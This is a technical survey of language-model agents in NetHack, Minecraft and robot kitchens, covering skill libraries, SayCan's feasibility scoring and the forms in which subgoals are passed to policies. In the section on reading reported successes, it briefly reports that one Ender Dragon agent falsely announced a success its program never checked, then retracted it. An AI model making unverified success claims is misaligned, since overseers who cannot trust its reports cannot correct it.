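The game begins on level 1, and a typical agent with primitive actions never left it. Skills almost tripled progression and cut the average cost per episode by 86%. Ordinary code carries out most of the steps in a skill, so agents made about a fifth as many calls to the language model. GPT-5 accounts for most of the average cost, at $50.41 per episode with primitives and $6.44 with skills, but the other 13 models also became cheaper, falling from an average of about $0.80 to $0.14.

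The effect of the skills on an agent's progress is also clearest with GPT-5. It reached level 4 in 84% of episodes with skills and 3% with primitives. It reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 47% of episodes with skills and 3% with primitives. It reached level 8 in a quarter of episodes with skills and in none with primitives.

On seven tasks from MiniHack, a set of smaller tasks built from the same game, skills raised GPT-5's success rate by an average of 55 percentage points. With skills, it did almost perfectly on three tasks that test exploration, and its success at finding a wand of death and using it on a minotaur rose from 28% to 97%. The hardest task starts with a large maze and then requires several items in the right order. GPT-5 never completed it with primitives and completed it in only 25% of episodes with skills, so long sequences remained difficult even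 when each part was a single command.

The experiment measures the value of the skill library as a whole, so part of the gain may come from the game knowledge it contains rather than from easier movement. One skill, "engrave_elbereth", writes a word on the floor that frightens many monsters, and another, "dip_for_excalibur", dips a sword into a fountain to try to get a legendary one. Seeing these names in the list of commands also gives a model hints about strategy. Cupiał and colleagues debugged the skills partly by watching GPT-5 play, so the library may suit GPT-5 better than other models.

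### Why primitive actions still help

A library of skills can leave an agent stuck in a situation that the library's programmers didn't foresee. In one episode where GPT-5 could use both skills and primitive commands, it was in a vault, and a guard demanded that it drop its gold. The library had skills for dropping cursed items, spare armour and unidentified potions, but none for dropping gold, so GPT-5 could not have complied using skills alone. It called "explore", which did nothing, and the guard repeated the demand. GPT-5 then used the primitive commands "drop" and "$" to put down all 650 gold pieces, walked east along the exit corridor, and went back to using "explore".

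In another episode, the right skill existed but failed. GPT-5 called "fight_ranged" against a gas spore, a monster that explodes when it dies, so it is best killed from a distance. The skill reported that the character had no ranged weapon, although it was carrying a javelin. GPT-5 manually entered the throw command, the javelin's inventory letter and the direction, and killed the spore. It then walked to its weapons and called "pickup_weapon" to recover them.

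The extra freedom makes the task harder, because the model must choose a level of control as well as decide what to do. Before it dropped the gold, GPT-5 opened and cancelled unrelated menus and walked north and back again. Across the 14 models, those given both kinds of command achieved 95% of the progression they achieved with skills alone, at 2.3 times the cost. Some weaker models did much worse with both, such as Gemma3-12B, whose progression fell from 0.89% with skills alone to 0.13%.

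Cupiał and colleagues selected the two episodes to illustrate recovery, so they don't show how often it happens. In a more systematic test, they removed one family of skills at a time and had Gemma-4-31B play 64 episodes under each condition. Removing the exploration and navigation skills, which include those for using stairs, hurt performance most under both interfaces. Without them, an agent limited to skills could barely advance through the dungeon. Access to primitive actions generally reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them.

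### Learning with better commands

The choice of commands also affects what an agent learns from practice. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3.5-4B, with PPO under each interface, using changes in the game score as the reward. After 264 updates, the models had gained 7.2 times as many dungeon levels with skills as with primitives, and 8.6 times as many with both.

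| Deepest dungeon level | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, primitives only | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Llama, skills only | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Llama, both | 1.48 | 4.80 |
| Qwen, primitives only | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Qwen, skills only | 2.45 | 5.51 |
| Qwen, both | 1.81 | 4.97 |

Those multiples depend heavily on the measure. In game score, which the training rewarded, the average gain with skills was only about 1.7 times the gain with primitives (415 points against 240). The primitive-only agents did learn, but mostly to score points near the surface. The training budget was counted in model decisions, and one skill can cover many steps of the game, so the agents with skills probably played more of the game in the same number of updates. They also improved faster in wall-clock time, which matters more for the cost of training.

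Demonstrations improved performance further. Cupiał and colleagues first trained Qwen to imitate 1,024 episodes in which Gemma-4-31B played with skills, then applied reinforcement learning. Qwen reached 5.25% progression, compared with 4.36% without the demonstrations. GPT-5 reached 4.64% with the same skills and no training on the game, so such training can make up for a large difference in model size.

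All of these agents remained far from winning, although the limit of 5,000 steps per episode left them little chance of a win. The study tests the value of a good skill library that has already been built, so it doesn't show that an agent can acquire such skills itself. People wrote and tested the skills and kept them fixed, whereas SCALAR's agent learns its own.

### Reading a reported success

For any game-playing system, Luo and colleagues recommend asking what the game or workflow supplies and what it leaves to the AI. For agents that plan with a language model, the most important kinds of support are perception, navigation, help with legal moves, and completion tests. The table compares the support available to three systems from this section and to Baker and colleagues' Minecraft policy, which was trained on video and uses native controls.

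| | Voyager | Ender Dragon agents | CodeHack, skills only | Baker and colleagues' policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Text drawn from game data | Game data, including hidden blocks | Text and a remembered map | Learned, from screen images |
| Navigation | Pathfinding plugin | Pathfinding plugin | Python skills | Learned |
| Legal moves | Helpers look up recipes and name missing materials | Library functions and error messages | Skills fill in menus and item letters | Learned |
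| Completion tests | Plugin for movement, GPT-4 for tasks | Plugin for movement, the agents' own checks for the rest | Built into each skill | None, as it has no planner |

Help with legal moves is the easiest kind to overlook. When a Voyager program tries to make a stick without enough wood, it gets a message that it needs two more planks. This hint, which Crafter never gives, replaces a lot of trial and error.

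Completion tests can affect which tasks an agent attempts. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 not to propose tasks such as building and planting, because the text available to the agent couldn't confirm the result. Even on the remaining tasks, the GPT-4 judge sometimes failed to recognise spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. The Ender Dragon agents had to check their own work, and one of them falsely announced a success because its program printed the message without testing for it. The agent retracted the claim two minutes later.

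A result obtained with a generous interface is still useful to people whose own software offers similar commands, but they can conclude less from it about a robot or game that lacks them. The same questions also help distinguish achievements that sound identical. Faldor and colleagues mention two community projects whose agents also killed the Ender Dragon. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 high-level Minecraft tools and played on Normal difficulty, where monsters do more damage. The other paired a planner with a model that selects actions, and played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world chosen for speedruns.

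## How does a language model choose plans the agent can carry out?

A frozen language model can propose steps that the agent can't perform. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who spills a drink and asks a kitchen robot for help. The model may suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one in the room or the robot can't use it. Other suggestions fail only because they come too early. The robot may have a skill for picking up a sponge, but it can't use that skill while the sponge is on the other side of the kitchen.

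The best recent models make these mistakes much less often. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 language models as planners for robots and similar agents. Five produced feasible plans more than 90% of the time, but eight fell into the lowest of three groups. Some infeasible plans included actions whose preconditions were unmet, and others left out a required action.

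### From free text to permitted steps

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang et al. (2022) measured how often a language model's plans could be carried out in VirtualHome, a simulated household that accepts 42 kinds of action, such as "walk" and "open". They showed a model one example plan and asked it to plan another task, such as making breakfast. The largest GPT-3 model wrote sensible plans in ordinary English, but the simulator could run only 7.79% of them. Some steps had the wrong format ("I first walk to the bedroom") or the wrong verb ("open TV" instead of "switch on TV"). Others involved things the simulator didn't recognise, such as chocolate milk. A plan also failed if it broke a precondition, for example by taking milk out of a closed fridge.

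Huang and colleagues added a procedure that replaces each step with a permitted one:

1. The language model proposes several wordings of the next step.
2. A second frozen model converts the proposals, and all 47,522 steps that the simulator permits, into vectors that represent their meaning.
3. The system selects the permitted step that is closest in meaning to a proposal, with a bonus for proposals that the language model considered likely.
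4. It adds the permitted step to the prompt, so the next proposal follows on from something the agent can do.

If no permitted step scores highly enough, the plan ends there. The procedure also picks the example plan to suit the task.

With these changes, the share of GPT-3's plans that the simulator could run rose from 7.79% to 73.05%. But human judges rated the new plans correct only 66.13% of the time, down from 77.86% for the original plans. Some proposed steps, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", had no single equivalent among the permitted steps, and some plans ended early because the simulator lacked a necessary action. Executability alone doesn't show that a plan is useful. A small GPT-2 model reached 39.40% executability without any of these changes, mostly by repeating the example plan, which was for a different task.

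The procedure never observes the scene. It can establish that "grab milk" is a permitted phrase, but not whether there is any milk.

### Multiplying usefulness by feasibility

SayCan, the system that Ahn and colleagues built, adds information about the present state. Each skill has a short description, ℓ, and an estimate of its chance of success from the current state, s. Given an instruction, i, the system chooses the skill with the highest value of

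p(ℓ | i, steps so far) × p(success | s, ℓ)

The language model provides the first factor by scoring every description on the list as a possible next line of the plan. It doesn't write freely, so it can't choose a skill that the robot lacks. The second factor can come from reinforcement learning. If a skill earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, then its value in a state is its probability of success there. Multiplying the two factors assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress on the task.

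The robot carries out the chosen skill, the system adds the skill's description to the plan, and the scoring starts again from the new state. The loop ends when "done" gets the highest score.

Suppose that someone asks for help with a spill while the robot is far from the sponge. The numbers here are invented.

| Skill | Language model's probability | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
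| "Pick up the sponge" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| "Find a sponge" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| "Go to the table" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| "Put down the sponge" | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| "Done" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The language model scores "pick up the sponge" higher, but the robot can't do that yet, so the system chooses "find a sponge". Once the robot is beside the sponge, the estimate for picking it up rises, and the system can choose that skill next. The project's website, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, shows a real run in which the system chose "find a sponge" over "pick up the sponge" for the same reason.

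### The kitchen trial

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on a wheeled robot with one arm, using PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They wrote or collected 101 instructions involving 15 objects and 5 locations. Some needed a single skill and others more than ten. The robot attempted them in a mock kitchen, where its skills had been trained, and in a real office kitchen. Three people judged each plan and each video of the robot's attempt, and a plan or attempt counted as a success if at least two of them judged it successful.

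| | Correct plan | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% |

Planning transferred to the real kitchen better than movement did. The gap between planning and execution success rates was even larger when Ahn and colleagues added skills for using drawers. In 21 attempts, every plan was correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks, mainly because it didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

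When Ahn and colleagues removed the feasibility estimates and let the language model's score decide alone, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. A version based on Huang and colleagues' method, in which the model wrote freely and the system matched each step to the nearest skill, reached 74%. On these figures, the estimates roughly halved planning errors compared with the language score alone, a smaller benefit than the near doubling of performance that Ahn and colleagues describe. The estimates helped most on 11 instructions that tested awareness of the robot's situation, such as whether it was already holding the can. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, against 18% without the estimates.

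Of the errors that remained, 65% came from the language model and 35% from the feasibility estimates. On long tasks, the model often chose "done" too soon, for example after bringing one of two objects. PaLM dates from 2022, so these results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what language models can do. The split in errors still shows that a better language model would have fixed only part of the problem.

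### What can go wrong with a feasibility score

SayCan's list of skills is fixed while the robot works. A programmer can add a skill by supplying a policy, a description, an estimate of success and an example for the prompt, but the planner can't create one. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), this kind of planning still doesn't support tasks that need a missing skill.

The choice is also greedy, because the score covers only the next skill. Suppose a one-armed robot has to put a can into a closed drawer. Picking up the can is useful and easy, so it may score highest, but then the robot has no free hand to open the drawer. Text2Motion, a later system, estimates the feasibility of whole sequences. In an example with invented numbers, picking up the can first might succeed 90% of the time, and opening the drawer with a full hand 5% of the time, so the whole sequence would succeed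 4.5% of the time. Opening the drawer first might succeed 80% of the time, and picking up the can afterward 90% of the time, so that sequence would succeed 72% of the time. To make this comparison, the system must predict the state after each skill. *Physical AI* reports that Text2Motion combines learned estimates of success with geometric reasoning.

Either way, the estimates have to be accurate. In the sponge example, if the robot wrongly put its chance of picking up the sponge at 0.60, the product would be 0.30, and the robot would try to grasp a sponge that was out of reach. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that such estimates have to represent failure as well as success, which requires more accuracy than learning a good policy usually does. A policy can work well without experience of hopeless situations, but its estimate of success in them may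 then be meaningless.

SayCan's estimates needed a lot of manual adjustment. Of the main skills, only picking up objects used a learned value. Its raw values ran from about 0.2 when the skill was impossible to 0.5 when it succeeded, so Ahn and colleagues rescaled them to 0–1. They fixed the estimate for putting an object down at 1, relying on the language model to suggest it only after a pick. The estimate for moving to a place depended on distance, with a scale of 100 metres, so it would hardly vary within a kitchen. They set "done" at 0.1 so the robot would stop if nothing else looked possible.

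Written rules can replace some of these estimates. In *SAGE* (2026), about 250 lines of rules check each step's preconditions, such as having found an object before picking it up, and block infeasible steps without calling the language model. The rules raised the share of steps that succeeded by up to 11 percentage points for a planner with no other check, but by only 2 points for SAGE's own planner, which already checks its plans.

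*Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) applies rules to complete plans. It simulates each skill's effects on a description of the scene, then scores the plan as the share of skills whose preconditions hold when they are due to run. It also calculates whether the arm can reach the required positions and how close it would come to obstacles. These checks are easy to inspect, but they depend on an accurate description of the scene. A rule that the gripper must be empty also can't be used to estimate how likely a grasp is to slip.

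A feasible plan can still be dangerous. Among the five models with the most feasible plans in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, a measure called safety precision ranged from 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.4% for GPT-5. A planner therefore needs a separate safety test, such as checking the distance from fragile objects.

### Suggestions that fade during training

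A language model's advice can also help an agent that is still learning which skill to choose. The agent tries the suggested skills more often, and rewards from the environment determine whether it keeps choosing them. *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents* (Prakash, Oates and Mohsenin, 2023) uses GPT-3.5 this way, with an agent that has a set of ready-made skills and trains a high-level policy to choose among them. Before each choice, the system gives the model the goal and the agent's last two actions, then asks for a yes or no on whether the agent should use each skill.

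The system adds the answers to the policy's own preferences:

skill ~ Categorical[π(s) + λ · log softmax(F)]

Here, π(s) contains the policy's unnormalised score for each skill, F contains a 1 for each "yes" and a 0 for each "no", and λ is the weight of the advice. At λ = 1, a "yes" multiplies a skill's probability relative to a skill that got a "no" by e, about 2.7. If an untrained policy chooses evenly among ten skills and the model approves only one, that skill's probability rises from 10% to about 23%. The agent still tries the other nine, so it can discover whether the advice was wrong. During training, λ falls gradually to 0, and the finished agent no longer uses the language model.

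Prakash and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, Crafter and SkillHack, a set of tasks based on NetHack. In MiniGrid, the agent had to find the right key, unlock a door and reach an object, with a reward only at the end. With a language model's advice, it learned faster and succeeded more often than hierarchical agents without a language model, including one with extra hand-designed rewards for each subtask. It also beat an unadvised hierarchical agent on two SkillHack tasks and two Crafter tasks, although the researchers had made Crafter easier by slowing the loss of health and reducing the dangers. On a real robot arm, an advised agent learned to tidy blocks and swap their positions in fewer attempts.

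In MiniGrid, the trained agent did about as well as one that simply followed the language model's choices, so the main benefit there was that the agent no longer needed the model after training, not that it had better plans. The advised agent also had an unusual advantage in one task, where some rooms held defective keys that only the written goal identified. An agent that couldn't read the goal would probably have had to learn about them by trial and error. In all of these tests, the agent already had the low-level skills it needed, and the system had a text description of what the agent had done.

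Asking the language model about each option works best when there are few options. *LaGO* (2026) notes that methods of this kind are still limited to actions in text or a small set of discrete choices, which excludes direct control of a robot's joints. *PriorZero* (2026) instead uses the language model's preferences at the first step of a search through possible futures. A learned model of the environment then evaluates what would follow, so the search can reject a plausible suggestion if its predicted results are poor. However, PriorZero also trains the language model rather than keeping it frozen.

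### A goal function written once

Querying a language model throughout millions of training steps takes a lot of computation, even if each question is short. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces SGRL, a system that avoids most of these queries by having a language model write a program that chooses goals. The program takes a text description of the game and returns three goals with priorities. It covers survival needs, the order in which tools depend on one another, and the achievements still to unlock. Every 2 million steps, the language model updates the priorities to suit the agent's progress, without changing the rest of the code.

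The agent's policy receives the goals as an extra input and chooses primitive actions. For each new goal, a language model lists the relevant actions, and the system saves the list for reuse. If the goal is to mine iron, the list contains the four movement actions and "do", and excludes Crafter's other 12 actions. When the agent has three goals, it may use any action on at least one of their lists.

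This restriction, or mask, could trap the agent if a list is wrong, so Qi and colleagues let excluded actions back in at random with probability ξ. At the start of training, ξ is 1 and the mask has no effect. It falls smoothly to 0 by 40% of the way through, then rises again and stays at 1 for the last fifth of training. When ξ is 0, the agent can take only the actions the language model listed for its goals. The list for "sleep" contains only the sleep action, for example, so an agent under attack could not move away unless another of its goals permitted it.

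Qi and colleagues compared SGRL with ordinary PPO and with ELLM and AdaRefiner, two methods that consult a language model throughout training, in this case every 200 steps. Each agent got 5 million steps in Craftax-Classic, the fast version of Crafter. The score averages the success rates on all 22 achievements, with extra weight for rare ones. The training times below are calculated from the reported speeds.

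| Method | Score | Reward | Steps per second | Time for 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8% | 13.0 | 1,850 | 45 minutes |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5% | 12.3 | 30 | 46 hours |
| ELLM | 28.4% | 12.2 | 90 | 15 hours |
| PPO | 24.8% | 11.9 | 13,530 | 6 minutes |

SGRL first collected a diamond after about 3.7 million steps, and none of the other methods did so within 5 million. It learned more from each step than PPO and ran about 20 times as fast as ELLM and 60 times as fast as AdaRefiner.

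However, PPO could have taken about seven times as many steps as SGRL in the same time. Matthews and colleagues' results with PPO show how much fast practice can achieve in this game. SGRL's advantage matters more where the environment is slow. In the original Crafter, SGRL ran at 100 steps per second and PPO at 120, so the guidance added little time, and SGRL scored 30.5% against PPO's 18.5%.

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. After 10 million steps, the full version scored 43.9%, compared with 35.3% without priorities and 40.0% without the mask. A version whose mask stayed strict throughout scored 38.5%, worse than the version with no mask, although it had been slightly ahead of the full version at 5 million steps. The language model's restrictions helped early in training but limited the agent once it had learned enough to do better without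 them.

### When no skill fits

A planner limited to existing skills will sometimes choose the closest match even when that skill can't do the job. The system in *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* can train a new skill instead. Its frozen planner, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, divides an instruction into subgoals and picks a low-level policy, or "expert", for each one by comparing their descriptions. The robot tries the expert a few times, and the system accepts it if most attempts succeed. The planner uses the success rate to decide whether to keep the expert, switch to another or train a new one. If the planner reaches its limit on switches without success, the system automatically starts training a new expert.

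To demonstrate this, the researchers withheld the expert for opening a drawer. The planner first chose the experts for opening a door and for reaching. When both failed, the system trained a drawer expert. The new expert can use what the earlier experts learned, but training it doesn't change their weights, so the robot keeps its old skills.

A skill the planner requests must still be trained. In simulation, each new expert learned through reinforcement learning, with the help of 50 successful scripted examples. For the real robot, people recorded 35 demonstrations of each task by controlling the arm remotely. The experts succeeded in an average of 97.8% of trials across 12 simulated tasks, but this measures the low-level policies, not the planner's ability to notice a missing skill. On a real arm, the whole system completed a six-part task in four of five trials. The parts were always in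 the same order, so the planner had few chances to make a mistake.

The planner can also request a new skill before the robot attempts the task. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), the planner has to state whether the task needs a new skill and estimate the chance of success with the existing ones. The prompt includes a warning that estimates are uninformative if they always fall between 0.75 and 0.85. Requesting skills in advance avoids failed attempts, but the decision depends on the language model's estimate of how well the existing skills will work, which it may have to base on descriptions alone.

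### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in who checks feasibility, how often they call the language model, and whether anything can overrule a bad suggestion.

| Method | Who or what checks feasibility | Calls to the language model | Can a bad suggestion be overruled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A text-matching model, which checks only that a step is permitted | At every step of the plan | Only if no permitted step is close enough |
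| SayCan | Learned estimates and hand-set rules | Before every skill | Yes, by a low estimate of success |
| Prakash and colleagues | The environment, through rewards | For each new situation in training, then none | Yes, by the trained policy |
| SGRL | The environment, through rewards | To write the goal program, update priorities and list actions for new goals | Yes, except while the mask is strict |
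| Continual-learning system | Trial runs of each expert | To divide the task and choose experts | Yes, after repeated failures |

Trying a skill is the most direct test of whether it works, and in a game it may take only a few seconds. On a robot holding a glass, a failed attempt can break something, so it is useful to have an estimate or a rule that can reject the skill first. But advance checks can't catch every failure. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan couldn't easily react when a skill failed despite a high estimate. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, gave the language model reports of success or failure and descriptions of the scene so that it could change the plan.

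## In what form is a subgoal passed down?

The form in which a subgoal reaches the low-level policy is called the goal interface. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ROCKET-1* that it limits what a two-level agent can do. Suppose someone wants the left of two identical cups on a table. A person could point to it, and a planner might send the subgoal in any of seven forms.

| Form | What the planner sends | What it leaves open or loses |
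|---|---|---|
| Skill number | 7, meaning "pick up a cup" | Which cup, unless each has its own number |
| Sentence | "Pick up the left cup" | Whose left, and where to grip |
| Symbolic condition | holding(cup_1) | How to hold it, and which cup is cup_1 if the robot loses track |
| Goal image | A picture of the gripper holding the left cup | Which details of the picture matter |
| Marked region | An outline of the left cup, with the label "pick up" | Where to grip, and what to do afterwards |
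| Latent vector | A list of numbers from inside the planner | Anything that training didn't teach the planner to include |
| Behaviour token | A code for a short stretch of behaviour | Differences between behaviours that share a code |

### Numbers, sentences and conditions

A skill number either selects one of several separate policies or goes into a single network as an input. Developers can train and test each skill on its own, but the numbers don't indicate how skills are related. If "pick up the left cup" is 7 and "pick up the right cup" is 8, the network has to learn from examples that the two are related. It is also hard to choose how much each skill should do. *From LLMs to Actions* points out that a language model may struggle to assemble a task from very small commands, such as joint angles, while very large ones restrict the robot to a few tasks.

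When a subgoal is passed down as a sentence, tasks are related through the words they share. The policy receives either the text or an embedding, a vector that represents the text's meaning, and it learns from demonstrations with written descriptions. It can act on "left" only if it learned the word from those descriptions, and which cup is on the left changes if the robot moves to the other side of the table. Cai and colleagues note that picking out one of several similar objects may take a long spatial description, which makes the training data harder to collect and the policy harder to train.

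A symbolic condition is a statement that a program can check, so it also serves as the completion test. Zabounidis and colleagues' SCALAR describes its skills with such conditions. A system can train a policy by rewarding it when the condition becomes true, but the wording has to be precise. If the condition is "holding a cup that is to the left of the other cup", the robot can satisfy it by picking up the cup on the right and moving it to the left of the other. Naming the left cup cup_1 at the start prevents this, but the robot's perception software then has to keep track of which of the identical cups is cup_1.

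### RT-H's language motions

Sentences can also describe movements instead of results. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained a robot to choose phrases such as "move arm forward" and "rotate arm right". At each step, a vision-language model with 55 billion parameters first chooses a phrase, given the camera image and the task, and then outputs an exact action, given the image, the task and the phrase. To get the left cup, the model might choose "move arm left" and then "move arm forward".

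A phrase like "move arm forward" doesn't completely determine the action. When the task was to pull a napkin from a dispenser, this phrase also produced a slight tilt that made the napkin easier to grasp.

People labelling these movements often misjudged when one ended and the next began, so Belkhale and colleagues wrote a program to label them instead. It reads how the robot's arm, base and gripper moved, drops the small changes and names the rest in order of size. The program produced more than 2,500 different phrases for 100,000 demonstrations.

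RT-H succeeded in 40% of trials on eight difficult kitchen tasks, with ten trials per task. RT-2, an earlier model that goes directly from task to action, succeeded in 25%. Choosing the right phrase was still a large part of the difficulty. RT-H's error in predicting recorded actions was 23.6, compared with 27.7 for RT-2, and fell to 17.8 when the researchers supplied the correct phrase.

A person can also correct the robot while it works by typing a different phrase. Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 corrected episodes per task and retrained only the choice of phrase on them, which raised success from 40% to 63%. When people corrected RT-2 by steering the arm remotely, training on the same number of episodes lowered its success from 25% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the remote-controlled movements were too different from those RT-2 had learned. They tried only one round of corrections,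 so more data might have changed the result.

Belkhale and colleagues tested whether the words themselves mattered by replacing each phrase with an arbitrary number. The robot did much worse, which they attribute to losing the structure of language. Another version of RT-H also used numbers, but each stood for one of 256 groups of similar actions. It did only slightly worse than RT-H on average, and did better on the hardest tasks, opening and closing a jar. Numbers can evidently work well if each one stands for a group of similar actions.

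### MineDreamer's imagined images

A goal image shows the policy the result it should produce. Training pairs are easy to collect because any later frame of a recorded video can serve as the goal for the frames before it. A picture of the gripper around the left cup, with the other cup still on the table, shows both which cup to take and how to hold it. But it also includes irrelevant shadows and background objects. A close-up with only one cup in view could match either cup.

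Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *MineDreamer*, had an agent generate its own goal images while playing Minecraft:

1. A vision-language model processes the instruction and the current screen, and its output guides an image generator, which draws a moment slightly further into the task.
2. A second network converts the drawing, the screen and the instruction into a vector.
3. A policy based on Baker and colleagues' Minecraft model uses the vector to choose keyboard and mouse actions, and the cycle repeats.

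The image generator learned from 500,000 examples taken from recordings of human play, logged with the times when the player broke a block or completed some other action. The simplest method pairs the frame at that moment with one from a fixed time earlier. A generator trained this way tends to draw the finished result whatever is on the screen. If it is told to break dirt while the player is looking at the sky, it may draw a broken dirt block in the sky. Zhou and colleagues therefore paired frames from varied points before and after the event, using the earlier ones to teach the generator the intermediate stages and the later ones to teach it to start again. With this data the agent collected 65.2 pieces of dirt on average, compared with 38.6 using the fixed interval.

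On five simple tasks, such as collecting wood and digging down, MineDreamer achieved 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as STEVE-1, an agent that follows written instructions. It found a diamond in 5 of 50 attempts, and STEVE-1 never did. Both agents use the same trained weights to choose actions, so the difference comes from the goals they receive. However, STEVE-1 converts its instruction into a goal without using the current screen, so some of MineDreamer's advantage may come from taking the scene into account rather than from using images as goals. When Zhou and colleagues generated an image only at the start, MineDreamer collected 23% less wood and 18% less dirt.

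Drawing a good image could take seconds, and some images showed things that could not happen.

### ROCKET-1's tracked regions

ROCKET-1, also a Minecraft agent, comes closest to passing down a subgoal by pointing at an object. GPT-4o breaks the task into interactions with objects, and a second vision-language model, Molmo, gives each object's screen coordinates. SAM-2, a video segmentation model, turns these coordinates into a mask covering the object and updates the mask as the view changes. The policy receives each frame with the mask as an extra layer, plus a label for the type of interaction, such as "mine block" or "approach".

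Cai and colleagues produced the training masks automatically from recorded human play. A Minecraft player usually has an object in the centre of the screen just before hitting or using it, so the researchers marked the centre of the frame at that moment and ran SAM-2 backwards through the recording to find the same object in earlier frames. During training they hid the mask 75% of the time, so the policy had to use what it had been shown earlier.

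One of the 12 tasks used to test ROCKET-1 closely resembles the choice between two cups. Sheep stand in two fenced areas, and the agent has to kill one in the right-hand area without killing any on the left. ROCKET-1 succeeded in 91% of 32 attempts with Molmo choosing the target. STEVE-1, with written instructions from a person, never succeeded. Across all 12 tasks, ROCKET-1 averaged 82% with Molmo and 95% when a skilled player marked the targets, while STEVE-1 averaged 19%.

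Success on the sheep task fell to zero when Molmo supplied a new point only every 30 frames, with no tracking in between. But tracking with the most accurate version of SAM-2 slowed the whole system to 2.4 frames per second, in a game that normally runs at 20.

The agent also can't mark something it hasn't seen. To find a sheep out of view, the planner has to steer the policy by marking other objects. *Physical AI* also notes that a mask can isolate an object without revealing its physical constraints. An outline of the left cup doesn't show whether the cup is full or which grip would hold it.

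### LCB's latent code

Latent Codes as Bridges (LCB), the system in *From LLMs to Actions*, passes down a vector with no predefined meaning. When someone asks the robot to act, a vision-language model, LLaVA, writes a reply that includes a special action token. A simple conversion turns the model's internal vector for that token into the policy's goal. In one set of tests, LLaVA updated the vector every 40 steps, and the policy kept acting on the latest one in between.

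The developers started with a policy that already followed short written commands. They first adjusted LLaVA to suit the policy, holding the policy fixed, and then trained the two together. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

L = λ₁ L_policy + λ₂ L_text + λ₃ L_match

The first term penalises actions that differ from the demonstrations, and the second penalises errors in LLaVA's written reply. The third keeps the vector close to the embedding of a written description of the subgoal, the kind of input the policy had already been trained on. The weights λ balance the three terms. The developers found the third term necessary, so even this latent interface depends on language during training.

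The main advantage of a vector is that training can use errors in the robot's actions to adjust the planner's output directly. This is difficult with a sentence, because choosing a word is a discrete step and ordinary gradient-based training can't send the error signal back through it. If the gripper keeps slipping off the left cup, training can shift the vector towards a better grip even if no word describes the difference.

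On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm must complete five tasks in a row, LCB finished all five in 9.9% of sequences. The same type of policy without LLaVA did so in 6.1%. This comparison is weak evidence about passing subgoals as vectors, because the instructions had been reworded and only LCB had a large language model to interpret them.

A more useful comparison comes from Language Table, where a robot pushes coloured blocks. Some tasks required reasoning, such as finding the block nearest a corner and pushing it to another of the same colour. A LLaVA model trained to write the exact command did about as well as a policy that was given the correct command, and LCB did as well or slightly better. Passing the subgoal down as an accurate sentence was therefore nearly enough for these tasks. But the LLaVA model that wrote commands could no longer hold a conversation, while LCB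 could still explain its choice in words.

### OmniJARVIS's behaviour tokens

LCB's vectors can vary continuously. *OmniJARVIS* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) instead builds a fixed vocabulary of behaviours, without written descriptions of them. An encoder compresses 128 frames of Minecraft play into five tokens, which have 8, 8, 8, 6 and 5 possible values, making 15,360 combinations. A policy receives the tokens and learns to reproduce the player's actions, so the encoder has to preserve the information the policy needs for this.

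Wang and colleagues then added the 35 token values to LLaVA's vocabulary and trained the model on 600,000 stretches of play. For each stretch, GPT-3.5 had written an instruction, a summary of earlier events and a line of reasoning. When the agent plays, LLaVA reasons in words and then outputs five tokens for the policy to follow. It produces new tokens at a fixed interval, which the paper gives as 32 steps in one place and 128 in another.

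On 30 tasks that each began with an empty inventory, OmniJARVIS succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 43% for DEPS, in which a language model writes subgoals for STEVE-1. The gap was widest on food tasks, where OmniJARVIS succeeded 44% of the time and DEPS 12%. Wang and colleagues explain that food tasks need little reasoning, and that STEVE-1 had seen too few descriptions of them in training. OmniJARVIS's behaviour encoder needed no descriptions, so it could learn from all of the recorded play.

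However, a behaviour code may be poor at picking out one object. GROOT-1, on which Wang and colleagues based their encoder, takes a video of the desired behaviour as its goal. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it killed the right-hand sheep in only 9% of attempts, slightly less than an agent given no instruction. A clip of someone picking up a left-hand cup might similarly teach the policy to pick up a cup, but not specifically the left one. OmniJARVIS's five tokens are a more compressed version of the same kind of goal.

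### DreamCan and a fairer comparison

Cai and colleagues compared agents with different goal interfaces on longer tasks. ROCKET-1 obtained a diamond in 25% of attempts, OmniJARVIS in 8% and DEPS in 2%. ROCKET-1 was the only one to dye wool pink, which it did 70% of the time. But the agents also had different planners and policies, so the results can't show how much the interface contributed.

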